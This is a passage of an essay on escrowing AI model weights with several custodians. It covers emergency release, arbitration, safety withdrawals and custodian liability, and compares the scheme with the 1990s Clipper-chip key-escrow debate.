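The 30-day objection period used in software escrow is too long for a model that stops within a day. Software customers can keep using the old program while they wait for the code, but the operator of a stopped model would have nothing to run. The custodians therefore need a temporary remedy they can grant quickly.

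Suppose the developer's broker stops responding on a Monday. The operator writes to all five custodians, and three of them confirm the failure from their own networks that evening. They release the key to the operator's listed servers for 30 days on the same terms as before, so the operator gains no new access. The developer then has five business days to object before the custodians consider a longer release.

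If the broker is working and refuses the key, the custodians should release nothing until an arbitrator has heard the case. The developer may have found that a server is missing or that the operator has broken the contract, and a temporary key would defeat the developer's revocation. A dishonest developer could invent a breach to pressure the operator, so the contract should set a fast hearing and compensation for a false refusal. The delay is unfair to an honest operator for a few weeks, but the operator can be compensated for lost business, while nobody can undo a theft of the weights.

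Safety withdrawals are harder to judge. A developer that discovers its model helps people make biological weapons will want to stop every copy, but it could also use safety as an excuse to retire an unprofitable model early. The arbitrator should have access to an independent evaluator who can examine the evidence in private, and the model should stay off until the evaluator reports.

The dispute over .wed shows how slow an ordinary appeal can be. After the emergency transfer in December 2017, the company went through mediation and then arbitration, and ICANN couldn't end its contract until October 2020. The British standby company kept the domains running in the meantime. A three-year dispute would probably outlast the commercial life of a closed model. The operator's contract could give the arbitrator 30 days to decide, allow one appeal, and keep the temporary arrangement in force until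 the dispute is settled.

Custodians also need a reason to follow the rules. SourceFile's contract excluded liability for lost profits and made the developer and the customer cover most of SourceFile's legal costs. Mezrich lists limited liability among the weaknesses of escrow agents. For a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, each custodian should carry insurance or post a deposit that it loses if it releases a share against the rules. Custodians that follow the rules should be protected from lawsuits. Otherwise, they will refuse every contested request.

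### The 1990s case against key escrow

Security researchers have good reason to distrust the term "key escrow". In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The government split each chip's key between two federal offices, which would give both halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen. In 1996, in an early example of conditional release, it offered companies easier export terms for stronger encryption if they promised to build products with key recovery.

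Clipper had few buyers, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to get round the part of the system that identified the key to investigators. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security experts published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They made several objections:

- a store of other people's keys attracts thieves and gives corrupt insiders a new opportunity;
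- escrow adds complicated machinery to systems that are already hard to secure;
- a system for governments around the world would involve thousands of companies and agencies and an enormous number of keys;
- escrow requires someone to keep keys that a secure system would otherwise destroy after use.

The government replied that police with a warrant needed to be able to listen, and that two offices and strict procedures would prevent abuse. But both offices belonged to the same government, so the split gave little protection against the government itself.

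Weight escrow avoids some of these problems. The developer and the operator agree to it by contract, and both benefit. There would be a few keys per model instead of one for every telephone, and the developer already keeps its key while it sells the model. Weight escrow also wouldn't expose anyone's conversations, as long as the deposited key opens only the weights. If the custodians also held keys to the tenants' data, the old privacy objection would apply in full.

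The objection that escrow attracts thieves remains, and it gets stronger as escrow becomes more popular. Five custodians holding the keys to every leading model would be among the world's most attractive targets. They would also have political power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt weights during training and that an oversight body, possibly several parties acting jointly, decide who gets the decryption key. Whoever controlled that body could keep a competitor's model off the market or shut down one that hospitals used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware custody of weights as a possible basis for international agreements, which would make theft or misuse of the keys even more harmful.

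Supporters can reply that power over a model is already concentrated, because today its developer can switch it off alone. Requiring three of five custodians to agree would spread that power if the custodians replaced the developer's control, but in the operator's contract they only add a second route to the key. Using different custodians for each model would limit the damage from any one failure, and a public log of requests and decisions would make favouritism easier to spot. These replies are good for a voluntary contract with a way out, but much weaker for a compulsory worldwide scheme, where a developer that distrusted the custodians would have no alternative.
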